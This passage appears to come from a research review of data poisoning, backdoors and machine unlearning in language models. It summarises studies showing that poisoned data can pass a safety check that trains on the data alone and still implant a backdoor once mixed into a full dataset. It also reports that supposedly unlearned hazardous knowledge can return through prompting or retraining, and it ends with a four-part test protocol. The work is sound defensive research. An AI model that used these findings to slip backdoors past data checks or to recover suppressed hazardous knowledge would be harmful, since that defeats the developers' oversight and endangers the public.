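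The effect has limits. Clarke and colleagues almost always trained LoRA adapters in their language models. With enough poisoned examples, about 50,000 in Gemma-3-4b-it, the trait appeared without any clean data. The German effect also vanished when they replaced the usual training algorithm, AdamW, with plain gradient descent. They mixed clean and poisoned examples in a single run, so the results do not suggest that later clean training would strengthen a backdoor. The results still weaken one kind of safety check, because a developer who tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding it to the full dataset.

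### Recovering what a model seemed to have unlearned

Researchers have tested for suppression most thoroughly with knowledge, because right answers are easy to recognise. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. One leading method had reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy, and in the best case all of it. Some of their methods did not change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Further training on unrelated material could also undo the unlearning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, report that a small amount of loosely related data can reverse it. A repaired model could therefore regain a harm during a routine update.

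Low scores can also come from damage instead of forgetting. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model answered postcode questions with nonsense and so got a perfect score for forgetting, yet the researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes an Anthropic study with a similar result for knowledge about hacking. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had once answered correctly.

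In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft (2026) tested whether prompting alone could recover unlearned facts. They taught a small Llama model the biographies of 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to try to make it forget two of them. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. Adversarial questioning still recovered the facts with a success rate of 72.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

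These rates probably overstate how much the models still knew. An answer counted as a success if an automatic judge gave it more than 0.2 out of 1. In a check of ten answers, the judge agreed with a human on seven, and in two of its three errors it gave credit for plausible but false details. There is no score for a model that had never seen the biographies, so it is hard to know how much credit guesses would earn.

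The language of the question may matter too. Gupta and colleagues found only 2.95% leakage when they translated the plain questions into seven languages. But *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested another unlearning method on similar invented facts and found that changing the language changed the conclusion about whether unlearning had worked.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. It counts two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, as erasing abilities in this sense, and accepts that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge. Gupta and colleagues' prompts seemed to recover facts from models that had gone through both methods. Whether an ability is judged erased under this definition can therefore depend on how thoroughly someone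 has searched for prompts.

### Facts that did not come back

Retraining gives a stricter test, but it has to rule out the possibility that the model is learning the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of historical events. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest:

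recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after the same retraining

The unlearning had mostly hidden the facts that the model had learned in pretraining, since the rate for these facts was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact.

The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people, then applied unlearning. Retraining on some of the birth years did not bring back the others, so the unlearning seems to have removed them. An early version of the experiment had suggested the opposite, but its data contained duplicate names with conflicting birth years.

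This is encouraging for post-hoc repair, because the poisoned examples in most of the studies described so far also entered the model through fine-tuning. But the result comes from only one dataset, and Gupta and colleagues' biographies came from fine-tuning as well. Random birthdays are isolated facts, which may make them unusually easy to remove. A disposition is different if, as OpenAI's researchers suggest, bad advice amplifies characters the model had already learned in pretraining, because removing everything that fine-tuning added would leave those characters in place. The realistic goal would then be a model that is no easier to make reckless than the original.

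### A test protocol

A developer can combine these lessons into four tests. Each should include the original and poisoned models for comparison, and the clean-twin model if there is one.

1. Standard prompts. These show whether the harm still appears in ordinary use. The developer should report the number of answers as well as the rate, because a model that gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts could still have a true rate of about 0.4%. A wide range of questions matters too, since the harm may come out on only a few of them.

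2. Prompts that resemble the training data. The developer can use held-out prompts from the poisoned dataset, then put standard questions into its subject, format and language. For the French dataset, this means questions about risky sports and general questions that call for an answer in French. If the training used an inoculation prompt, the test should include that prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* recommends that researchers state which routes to the information they have tested, and the same rule would suit claims about harm.

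3. Brief retraining, on copies of the model. One copy trains on ordinary benign data, to show whether a routine update would bring the harm back. Another trains on a few of the poisoned examples, alongside a copy of the clean-twin model. This comparison is essential because, unlike a list of unrelated birthdays, bad advice can teach recklessness from scratch. The harm is probably still in the repaired model if it returns faster there than in the clean-twin model. Both copies should train on the same answers, since answer length can change how quickly a model seems to realign. The developer should also read the answers. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the answers that multiple-choice scores counted as recovered looked genuine.

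4. The skill itself. Written answers should show whether the model still has the skill, both before and after the retraining. A judge should also score the same answers for harm. Otherwise a model could pass the skill test with reckless answers in fluent French and the harm test with sound advice in English.

A developer who no longer has the poisoned data must rely on guesswork for the second test. Few people would have guessed that telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters could make it claim to be Hitler.
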